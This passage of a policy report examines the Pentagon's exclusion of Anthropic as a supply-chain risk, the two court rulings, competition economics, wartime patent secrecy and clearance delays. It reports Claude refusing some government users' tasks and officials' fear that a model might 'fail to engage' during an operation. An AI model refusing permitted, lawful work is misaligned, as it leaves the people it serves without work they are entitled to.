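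Having more suppliers may also help staff judge the models' answers. Kahn told DefenseScoop that when staff can put the same question to several models, they learn sooner that the models differ in speed and accuracy. GenAI.mil users became able to do this on 31 August, when the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. If two models disagree about a satellite photograph, for example, an analyst has a reason to check it.

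### A way in for smaller firms

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, its main supplier, some smaller companies suddenly found it much easier to get meetings. They told Reuters about the change a few weeks after the designation, in a story that Military Times carried.

EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for the Pentagon to process a Space Force contract, and officials signed it within weeks of the break with Anthropic. The Navy went from meeting the company once or twice a month to several times a week. The military told EdgeRunner that it could reach Impact Level 6, the level for secret information, within three months. Tyler Saltsman, EdgeRunner's chief executive, said this normally takes 18 months or longer.

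Smack Technologies, a 19-person company in California, described a similar experience. It won a Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and by October had delivered a prototype that reportedly cuts months of operational planning to about 15 minutes, but progress then stalled. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the Marines invited Smack to several meetings about how to get the software into production in 2026.

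These accounts are good evidence that some of the delay was avoidable. If the Space Force could sign EdgeRunner's contract within weeks, the contract itself probably didn't cause the earlier year of delay. The accounts also support the suspicion that slow approval had kept the pool of developers small without anyone deciding to limit it.

They are much weaker evidence that approval times have fallen. EdgeRunner had received a forecast, not an approval, and the story doesn't report any company that went from application to Impact Level 6 in three months. Even if EdgeRunner managed it, other firms might not. Suppose an approvals office can handle six applications a year and twelve firms are waiting. If the office moves EdgeRunner to the front, EdgeRunner finishes sooner, but the firms it passed wait longer and the office still approves six a year.

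The firms that spoke to Reuters also had reasons to be enthusiastic. Both startups were attracting investors who had previously ignored them. Second Front, whose chief executive described a "massive increase in demand", sells help getting software onto secure Pentagon networks. Companies that still couldn't get a response from the Pentagon had less to tell a reporter.

One of the claimed gains looks too large. The Marines had budgeted for full production of Smack's software in fiscal 2027. The article puts the start of that year in October 2027, so it counts a start in 2026 as more than a year early. But the American government's fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so a start in June 2026 would have been four months ahead of the earliest planned date. The gain could still exceed a year if the Marines had intended to start late in that fiscal year, but the article gives no evidence of that.

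The companies also cannot prove that the dispute caused the change. Saltsman said, "I can't prove that the Anthropic drama sped this up", and Pentagon leaders were already pressing officials to buy AI faster. Finding out would require every firm's application and approval dates, before and after March 2026, and evidence of whether assessors carried out the same checks. If they did the same work in three months, the Pentagon gained suppliers without weakening security, but if they skipped some of it, the shorter time came partly from lower standards.

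### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws that let officials exclude such suppliers. Lawfare, a national security law site, identified only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025. The two laws define the risk differently, though they look similar.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
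| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, two to one |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Accepted | Rejected |
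| Claim that the process was unfair | Accepted | Rejected |

Congress passed the original version of § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that enemies could attack military computer systems through a globalised technology industry. The law covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult officials, notify Congress, and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth declared an urgent national security interest under that law so he could act immediately.

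In her California ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that once it has delivered a model, it can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government didn't rebut this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

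The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. But in his memo, Michael cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for distrust, and Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin pointed out that the same two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted Anthropic clearance and praised its work. Officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

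Lin also ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises her finding that Anthropic was enforcing contract terms in good faith, which is different from sabotage by an adversary. She held that Hegseth had no power under § 3252 to stop contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The procedure had problems too. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the one in the record came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The record did not describe the less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors.

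Lin rejected parts of Anthropic's case, including the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against individual agencies. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided the other case, in the D.C. Circuit, largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word referred to something hostile, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed beside it. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic deliberately controls how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product whatever the supplier's motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as RedState quotes him.

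The majority also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and the argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure how it would behave in the next one. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views. On fairness, he found it enough that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of its decision and let the company contest it afterwards.

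Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The D.C. Circuit explained that its decision was compatible with Lin's because § 4713 applies to "any person" and § 3252 only to "an adversary". That difference explains why the courts reached different results on the definition, but not why they disagreed on the free speech claims, where they looked at many of the same events and drew opposite conclusions about why officials had acted. Lin also reviewed more of the government's conduct, including the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to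 cut Anthropic off from military contractors altogether.

The courts also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin emphasised that Anthropic can't control Claude after delivery, while Katsas emphasised that Anthropic shapes it beforehand. Both are right, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it on a closed military network too, without any signal from its developer.

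The Pentagon could test for such refusals before using the model, and Lin noted that the record didn't explain why those tests would miss them. Katsas's worry still has some merit, because no test can cover every situation in a war. Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 is less alarming than it sounds, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

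The breadth of the majority's reading is a problem. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so under this reading most of them "manipulate" their products. The Secretary must still find a risk to national security, and he would have less reason to find one if a company accepted all lawful uses and trained its model accordingly. But then whether a company counts as a risk depends on whether it accepts the contract term, which is what Henderson objected to.

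On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth denied it the advance notice and chance to respond that the law provides. The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

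The full court had not announced by 20 November whether it would take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, so this is only a reasonable guess. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, and Lin's ruling against the wider measures still stands.

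### Refusing a supplier or banning it

An army has to know whether its equipment will work. If a model helping to intercept missiles stops because it classifies the task as autonomous warfare, people could die while officials argue about what the contract meant. The government also answers to voters, unlike its supplier. Joel Thayer, whose think tank filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, says a company can decline the military's business but can't become part of its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

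This is a good argument that the Pentagon should be able to refuse Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic didn't dispute that it could. The Pentagon could have let the agreement end and moved its work to systems bought from OpenAI or Google. Under its January policy, officials already had to require "any lawful use" in their AI contracts.

Supporters of the designation can answer that refusing to buy directly from Anthropic wouldn't have been enough. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude came through other companies, and Claude would have remained in Palantir's software. Changing those companies' contracts one by one could have taken a long time, while a designation reaches subcontractors immediately. That is an advantage, although removing Claude took seven months anyway.

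But unlike an ordinary refusal, a designation can also drive away a company's other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. In a forecast made for a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though the March injunction prevented much of the harm. Even so, other suppliers can see that saying no to the Pentagon might cost them far more than a Pentagon contract.

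The government's other conduct makes it harder to believe that security was the only reason for the ban. According to press reports cited in the Northern District of California's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. There may have been a good explanation, such as an urgent need for Mythos in cyber defence, but the government gave the court no evidence of one.

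Michael's memo describes a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" that became an unacceptable threat as the talks went on. This could happen without any change to Claude's software. A buyer can learn something about a supplier's reliability from how it negotiates, so the memo has some basis. But if a hard negotiation can turn a cleared company into a security risk, a buyer can use a security power to remove a supplier that is expensive, stubborn or critical of the government. Rivals and the public would find it hard to tell such a removal from a real security decision, especially if the evidence were secret.

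The eight companies that signed in May agreed to supply AI "for lawful operational use". Some may have no objection to any lawful use, while others may have doubts about what their models can safely do and have decided not to voice them. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of advanced AI. Developers know more than anyone about where their models fail, and an official deciding whether to connect a model to a weapon needs them to disclose those failures.

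## Do fewer bidders mean higher prices and less innovation?

Fewer bidders usually mean higher prices, but not always worse value. A supplier that might lose a contract to a rival has a reason to bid lower. Economists have measured this effect mostly in ordinary government purchases, such as software, building work and office supplies.

### Why the first few rivals matter most

Suppose a ministry wants to buy a year of AI testing. Each capable supplier's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between £2 million and £5 million, whatever the others' costs are. The suppliers undercut each other until only one remains. The second-cheapest supplier drops out when the price falls to its cost, so the winner is paid the second-lowest cost.

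With *N* suppliers, the costs divide the £3 million range into *N* + 1 gaps of equal average size. The second-lowest cost is two gaps above the bottom, so the expected price is £(2 + 6/(*N* + 1)) million.

| Bidders | Expected price (£m) | Winner's expected cost (£m) | Winner's expected profit (£m) | Saving from one more bidder (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
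| 4 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 18 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Governments more often use sealed bids, where the winner gets the price it bid. Suppliers then bid more than their costs, and under the same assumptions the expected price is the same.

The first few rivals lower the price the most. A third bidder saves the ministry £500,000, while a nineteenth saves it about £16,000. A cap that cuts the field from eight to three therefore raises the price by £0.83 million, much more than one that cuts it from eighteen to eight. Half of that £0.83 million is extra profit for the winner, and the other half is waste, because the cheapest of three suppliers usually has higher costs than the cheapest of eight.

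A buyer can gain more from having a second bidder than from bargaining hard with only one. Suppose the testing is worth £5 million to the ministry. With one supplier, the ministry's best take-it-or-leave-it offer is £3.5 million, which the supplier accepts half the time, so the ministry gains £0.75 million on average. With two suppliers and no bargaining, the ministry always gets the work, pays £4 million on average, and so gains £1 million on average.

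The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved a general version of this in 1996. They showed that a simple auction with one extra bidder beats the best possible bargaining with the original bidders if the bidders don't collude, their costs are independent and come from the same range, and the spread of costs is reasonably regular. The extra bidder must also be able to do the work for less than it is worth to the buyer. The result leaves out the cost of finding and checking that bidder and treats everyone's work as equally good, and both omissions matter a great deal for secret work.

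The savings also depend on how much suppliers' costs differ. If every supplier's cost lay between £3.4 million and £3.6 million, the expected price would be £3.53 million with two bidders and £3.42 million with eighteen. The ministry would save only about £110,000 by inviting sixteen more firms, and could easily spend more than that on vetting them.

The first rival matters enough that some governments require one. A 2012 Czech reform made it illegal to award a contract after receiving only one bid, according to *Managing Procurement Auction Failure* (2025). In Texas road auctions, far fewer contracts attracted only one bidder than the number of interested firms would suggest. The paper's explanation is that officials and bidders both expected the state to cancel auctions with too little competition.

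Officials can also reduce the number of bidders by keeping contracts just below the size that requires an open tender. In Colombia, contracts bunched just under that threshold drew an average of 3.52 bidders, compared with 6.97 for those just above it, according to *Discretion at the Margin* (2026).

### Cheaper bids and worse performance

The most useful study of competition in defence buying uses an arbitrary threshold. The US military normally had to advertise contracts on a government website if it expected them to be worth more than $25,000, while a notice on the office bulletin board was enough for smaller ones. A $26,000 contract isn't very different from a $24,000 one, so a sudden change in results at $25,000 probably comes from the advertising.

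In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) used this rule to study about 86,000 contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. The average contract received 3.5 offers, and one in four received only one. Officials could choose to advertise smaller contracts and could claim exemptions for larger ones, so the share advertised rose only from about 30% to 50% at the threshold. After accounting for this, the researchers found that advertising a contract increased the number of bids by roughly 60% and lowered the price by 6%.

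The worked example above would predict a fall of about 14% for the same increase in bidders. Suppliers' costs for routine military purchases probably vary less than the costs in the example.

But advertised contracts also went over budget and over schedule more often. Among firms whose contracts the researchers could compare over time, advertising raised the share of contracts with cost overruns by 7.6 percentage points and the share with delays by 5.0. When they compared each firm only with itself, both effects shrank so much that they could have been due to chance. This suggests that advertising attracted different firms, some of which were worse at the job, rather than making the same firms do worse work.

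The harm was concentrated in the quarter of purchases that Carril and colleagues classed as most complex. Those purchases also had the largest price cuts, 9.6% on average compared with 4% for the simplest quarter. To weigh the two effects, the researchers built a model of how officials choose bidders and how firms decide what to offer. It implies that the military should advertise nearly all of its simplest purchases and few of its most complex ones, where the overruns cost more than the lower prices save. Doing so would save about $104 million a year, or 1.5% of the spending in the model.

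When officials didn't advertise, they could invite firms they already knew, and those firms were less likely to go over budget. This is the best evidence in this section for a restricted pool. An official buying AI tests could reasonably make the same argument, since a bad test is hard to recognise from the bid.

But the military gave nearly all of these contracts to the lowest bidder that met the specification, so officials could rarely reject a low bid over doubts about how well the firm would perform. Part of the harm from open competition may therefore come from choosing on price. When DSIT hired a partner for the AI Security Institute, it gave quality 70% of the score, so a cheap but weak bidder had a much smaller chance of winning.

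The "complex" purchases were also things like housekeeping and running buildings. The researchers ranked complexity by how far, on average, similar contracts went over budget. They excluded research and development, and nothing in the sample resembled a major weapons programme. AI testing is probably complex in the relevant sense, because the buyer can't specify everything in advance, but the study provides no basis for estimating a percentage for it.

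An earlier Italian study, which Carril and colleagues describe, found that publicity lowered prices without adding delays. The Italian auctions already had about 36 bidders on average. They also excluded suspiciously low bids instead of simply choosing the lowest, which may partly explain why delays didn't increase.

### Why officials often want few bidders

In the 2015 fiscal year, 44% of American federal contract spending went to contracts with a single bid. *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2021) argues that officials often had good reasons for awarding contracts this way, rather than acting out of laziness or corruption. The paper covers 6,981 federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications. Agencies negotiated 2,375 of them competitively and chose not to hold a competition for the other 4,606.

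The researchers modelled an official who decides how many sellers to approach, then bargains with them without knowing whether each has low or high costs. The official can get low-cost sellers to reveal themselves by offering a choice of contracts, such as a fixed sum or a lower starting price that may be adjusted later. This gets the official a fairly good price even from one seller, so a second adds less. In the model, officials receive an average of 1.6 bids when they negotiate, compared with 4.3 if they held a sealed-bid auction.

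The sellers also had similar costs. Kang and Miller estimate that 94% of them could do the average job at the lower cost, about $361,000, and that the rest would need about $41,000 more. Leaving bargaining aside, a second seller saves money only if the first has high costs and the second has low costs, which happens 5.6% of the time. The average saving from a second seller is therefore about $2,300, only about $600 more than the official spends on finding one. A third seller would save only about $140. If half the sellers had high costs, the model predicts that there would be 6.5 bids.

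This doesn't contradict Bulow and Klemperer, because they assume the buyer can find an extra bidder at no cost. For secret work, adding a bidder could cost far more than $1,700, since somebody has to sponsor, investigate and inspect it. On the other hand, the sellers might differ much more than those in the sample.

Kang and Miller inferred these costs from what officials did, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. With their model, they can't distinguish officials who prefer a supplier for the taxpayer's benefit from those who have private motives. But they found that officials acted as if opening a contract to competition cost them only $60, so red tape and favouritism probably explain little of the low number of bids. When agencies gave reasons for not opening a contract to competition, the most common, at 64%, was that one firm held the patent, copyright or brand, so there may have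 been no other seller to invite.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) examines what Italian officials do when the law lets them pick the bidders. Public works above €300,000 nearly always had to go to an open auction, while below that value the buyer could more easily invite chosen firms. The study compares projects above and below the threshold, leaving out road works because officials seemed to be adjusting the value of those projects to stay on one side of it.

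Giving officials a choice made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly from the same buyer. In the main sample, neither firms' discounts nor cost overruns got worse. There was some evidence of longer delays, but it disappeared under other methods, and in a smaller sample close to the threshold, projects finished sooner. Repeat winners also delivered faster, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, and firms with better records were more likely to win. The researchers conclude that officials were mostly rewarding good work rather than showing favouritism, but warn that the result may not hold in countries that regulate buying less heavily than Italy.

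In the main sample, officials with more freedom attracted about as many bidders as officials without it. The study therefore mostly compares two ways of choosing bidders rather than many bidders with few, so its result is not evidence that a cap is harmless.

Another problem with using any of these studies to defend a security list is that the Italian and American officials could prefer firms that had done good work for them before, while a facility clearance shows only that a firm can keep secrets. If a ministry limits its pool to the three laboratories that already hold clearance, it gives up competition without getting the benefit that made restricted competition work elsewhere, unless it also knows that those three are good at testing models.

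### Asking for ideas or ordering a product

A buyer of research cares less about getting a known product cheaply than about finding something it didn't know existed. The US Air Force ran something close to an experiment on this. It gives small research awards to small firms, traditionally through "Conventional" competitions for very specific technologies, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

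*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won Air Force funding with firms that narrowly missed it. Three officials scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial promise, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out, so firms just above the cut-off were probably very similar to firms just below it. The comparison used 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and hadn't won such an award before.

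| Effect of winning | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Chance of later venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No positive effect |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Chance of winning further awards from the same programme | No effect | Increased |

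These are large effects. The increase in Pentagon contracts equals 69% of the sample average. The Open awards were also smaller, about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. Conventional awards mainly helped firms win more Conventional awards, which gave the Air Force regular suppliers but few technologies it went on to use.

The later Pentagon contract is a good sign that the military found the firm useful, but it may not have involved the same technology as the award. An award can also attract investors by making a firm look promising, whether or not its product is good. The best-known success is Anduril, now a large maker of military drones and software. It won its first government contract through an Open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million of military contracts by the end of 2023. One company's success doesn't prove much about the programme, but it shows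 how much a buyer can lose by excluding a capable newcomer.

Applicants to Open competitions were four times as likely to have had venture capital already (9.7% against 2.3%), so the results may reflect better firms rather than the Open format. One way Howell and colleagues made the firms more comparable was to look at those that had applied to both kinds of competition (507 firms, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*), and they still found large differences. They also found that Conventional competitions with vaguer requirements led to more patents than those with precise ones.

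The researchers tested how much freedom firms had to propose ideas, not how many firms the government let in. Openness helped even among broadly the same firms, so a ministry with only three cleared laboratories could probably get some of the benefit by asking them an open question, such as how they would look for biological risks that nobody has thought of. But it would miss the rest, because part of the programme's value came from reaching younger firms without defence contracts and from ideas that officials didn't know they lacked. A cap on suppliers reduces the number of people who might have such ideas.

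None of the projects in the programme were classified, so the study can't show whether an open call works as well when the buyer has to hide what it already knows. A firm could spend months proposing an idea that the government rejected years ago for secret reasons, and officials might not be able to tell the firm why.

### What wartime secrecy hid and what it cost

In July 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Examiners passed any application they thought concerned national defence to specialists from four government agencies. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the office stopped examining the application and forbade the inventor to disclose it. Inventors couldn't appeal, though they could offer their work to the government and hope for payment later. By 1941, they faced up to two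 years in prison for disobeying.

The office had issued 11,182 of these orders by June 1945, covering radar, codes, synthetic rubber and much else. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this sudden end to study the effects of the secrecy.

The secrecy orders seem to have worked. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, and found few mentions of them in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. This is good evidence that the orders kept the ideas from the public, but weaker evidence that they kept them from the enemy, since a spy who learned about an invention wouldn't have published it.

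The orders also drove firms out of the affected fields. If a large share of a firm's patent applications in a field had been ordered secret, the firm was less likely to patent in that field after the war, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. They could not sell their secret inventions to the public and had no government customer for them.

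Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. But large firms would have found it easier to rely on trade secrets, and they changed their behaviour less. So Gross thinks small firms probably did cut back or redirect their research. A company that has moved its chemists to another subject may not move them back when the rules change.

Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched old catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical catalogue included about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues included almost none of the terms from secret patents, but the gap had disappeared by 1949. This evidence covers only one company, and its customers may have been able to buy something similar elsewhere.

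Finally, patents that stayed secret for a long time received fewer citations from later patents than those kept secret briefly. Secret patents as a group ended up with more citations than ordinary ones, because officials tended to seal the most important inventions, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have hidden this loss. Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy partly avoids this problem. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing because outsiders could not build on work they had never seen.

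The wartime orders were harsher than a modern contract for secret AI research. A laboratory that signs such a contract chooses to do so, knows the rules in advance and gets paid. Secrecy should therefore harm the laboratory less, but it could harm everyone else just as much. If a cleared team finds a better way to detect that a model is hiding an ability, and the method stays secret, outside researchers can't use, correct or improve it. Keeping the answers to a set of biological questions secret does much less damage, because few inventions would build on those answers.

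### Consolidation among defence contractors

Most of the studies above follow contracts or firms for a few years. Over a longer period, a buyer that keeps buying from a small group of suppliers can also change the industry. Suppose eight firms can do the AI testing in the worked example, but the ministry invites only three and pays £3.50 million instead of £2.67 million. If the other five then move into different work, opening the next contract to everyone won't lower the price, because only three firms are left.

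Something like this may have happened in American defence. Mergers left the military relying on a few large "prime" contractors, which sign the main contracts and hire other firms to do some of the work. Howell and colleagues found that the primes they tracked received 30 to 40% of the value of all defence contracts between 1976 and 2019. Their profits and assets rose substantially while their inventions fell behind.

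The researchers studied the six major contractors of 2019, including Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, and every company those six had bought since 1976. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. Microeconomic Insights reports that in 1976 this group produced about 15% more innovation than similar firms outside defence. By 2019 it produced 15% less, or 40% less when the researchers excluded the contractors' citations of their own patents.

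The decline since the early 1990s coincided with the wave of mergers, as a summary for the Cato Institute points out, but that doesn't prove the mergers caused it. Software companies transformed the civilian economy in the same years, which would have made an old aircraft maker look less inventive even without any mergers. Patents are also a poor measure of secret work. The Pentagon seems to have blamed both the lack of new firms and the industry's isolation. In a 2019 memo that appears in LSE's *Bottom-up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021), one of its under secretaries complained that important new technology came from outside a "technologically isolated defense industrial base".

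An industry can become closed even when it has many firms. About a third of the Pentagon's research spending goes to smaller companies. But by 2019, about 75% of the winners in its small-business research programme had also won in the previous three years, compared with about 50% in the Energy Department's version. Policymakers call firms that depend on these awards "SBIR mills", after the programme's initials. A ministry with forty approved AI testers could have the same problem if it kept hiring the same five.

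### How far this carries over to frontier AI

Few companies can build a frontier model. The Pentagon chose four developers for its frontier AI agreements in 2025, and if those were the only realistic candidates, no procurement rule could have produced eighteen bidders. The worked example suggests that excluding a bidder raises the price more when there are few to begin with. Going from four bidders to three raises the expected price by 9%, and going from three to two raises it by a further 14%.

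However, a developer's costs differ from those in the example. Training a model costs the same whether or not the military buys it, and the developer normally recovers that money from millions of other customers. The government pays for the extra work of installing, securing and supporting the model on its own networks. Officials can see what other customers pay for the model, which limits what the developer can charge the government for it. A small pool of bidders is therefore more likely to raise the price of secure installation and support, which have no public price list, than the price of the model.

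An integrator can also offer a model that another company built, as Palantir did with Claude. If five integrators bid for a contract and all proposed the same model, they would compete on the cost of installing it, but the buyer would still depend on one developer. Counting bids can therefore make the market look more competitive than it is.

Testing models is different because many more organisations can do it. In one DSIT competition, 18 organisations bid for a single contract. If only three of them could have passed a security check in time, the formula gives an expected price 51% higher. With eight eligible bidders, the increase would be 15%. DSIT cared much more about quality than price in that competition, so losing bidders would probably have led to weaker proposals rather than a higher price.

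Testers' costs also seem likely to vary more than those of the software sellers in *Winning by Default*. A university group with its own laboratory may be able to run a biology study for far less than a consultancy that has to rent one. Robert Miller, who co-wrote the study of software sellers, told Carnegie Mellon University that agencies would look for more bidders if sellers' private costs varied more. By the same reasoning, a buyer of AI tests should usually invite more bidders than a buyer of standard software does, unless vetting each one costs more than it is likely to save.

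The Air Force results probably apply better to testing than to building models. Howell and her co-authors suggest, in Microeconomic Insights, that open calls suit technologies with low barriers to entry, an active civilian industry and separable parts. A new test for cyberattack skills fits that description fairly well, because a small team can write it and a government can add it to its existing tests. A frontier model doesn't fit, because an open call can't give a small firm the computing power to train one.

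The wartime evidence is also more worrying for testers than for developers, because the firms that left the field in the 1940s were small and had no government customer. A small testing company may have only a few possible buyers for a method of detecting biological risks, while a large developer that loses a secret contract still has its ordinary customers.

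## Which firms and experts does vetting keep out?

Vetting excludes few people by refusing them a clearance. It excludes far more at earlier stages, through nationality rules, delays and costs that lead them to give up or never apply. About 98% of American clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that discusses industrial security. But that figure covers only people who were eligible to apply and had an employer to sponsor them.

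### Experts who can't get clearance in time

In the United States, only citizens, including naturalised ones, can hold an ordinary security clearance. Most permanent residents have to wait five years before they can apply for citizenship. Non-citizens with a rare skill that a contract urgently needs can sometimes get a limited access authorisation, which covers nothing classified above SECRET.

Britain relies more on residence. Security Check clearance normally requires about five years in the country and Developed Vetting about ten, because officials need a British record to check. A shorter stay doesn't always rule someone out. Many posts are open to foreigners, but some are only for British citizens. A Canadian who moved to London three years ago to study AI safety might therefore have to wait for clearance, while an American employer couldn't get her ordinary clearance until she became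 a US citizen.

These rules matter a great deal in AI because many researchers have moved between countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Some who studied abroad have since become American citizens, so the rules exclude fewer people than these figures suggest. The data are also four years old.

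Eligible people still have to wait, and official figures can make the wait look much shorter than it is for contractors. In September 2026, ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, reported that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average. Earlier that year, the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees American vetting, had announced the fastest investigations in over a decade in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, with Top Secret cases taking 57 days. Both figures can be right because the 57-day figure covers only the investigation, which is one stage of the process, and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

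| What the figure covers | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, all cases, reported September 2026 | 197 | 243 |
| Contractors, whole process, fastest 90%, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 156 | 227 |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90%, same quarter | 92 | 205 |
| DCSA investigations only, fastest 90%, second quarter of fiscal 2026 | 44 | 57 |

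The second and third rows use the same measure for the same quarter. The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and the others from the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*. Contractors waited 64 days longer for a Secret clearance than the government-wide average. The government-wide data are a poor guide for an AI company because they include a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026).

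DCSA finished many old investigations, but the cases piled up at the next stage, where officials decide whether to grant the clearance. That stage now averages 126 days for a contractor's Top Secret case, compared with 97 for the investigation. The government-wide figures should be read with some caution because GAO has found the intelligence director's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

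The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80% of workers start before the final vetting decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. The estimate also covers many kinds of government job, and starting a job doesn't necessarily mean getting access to classified information. A new engineer may spend months on unclassified tasks while the classified part of the project goes ahead without her.

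In April 2022, UK Security Vetting completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases within its 95-day target, and by November it had reached 54%, still well below the goal of 85%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Jarvis (2025), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *Government Departments* that the service had consistently met its targets since April 2024. If the targets are still the same, most British applicants wait much less time than American contractors. But officials regularly review the targets, according to Jarvis (2025) in *Vetting*, so the number of days allowed may have changed since 2022.

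To see how nationality and delay combine, suppose a company with twenty specialists who test AI models for biological risk wins an 18-month contract that requires clearance. All the numbers here are assumptions. Eight of the specialists aren't citizens. Of the other twelve, three already hold clearance and nine need a year to get it. A year is longer than the current average, but the company may need its own clearance before it can put its staff forward.

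The two restrictions together reduce the work the team can provide from 360 person-months (20 × 18) to 108 (3 × 18 + 9 × 6).

| Restriction | Specialists at the start | Specialists after a year | Person-months | Share of the full team's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 360 | 100% |
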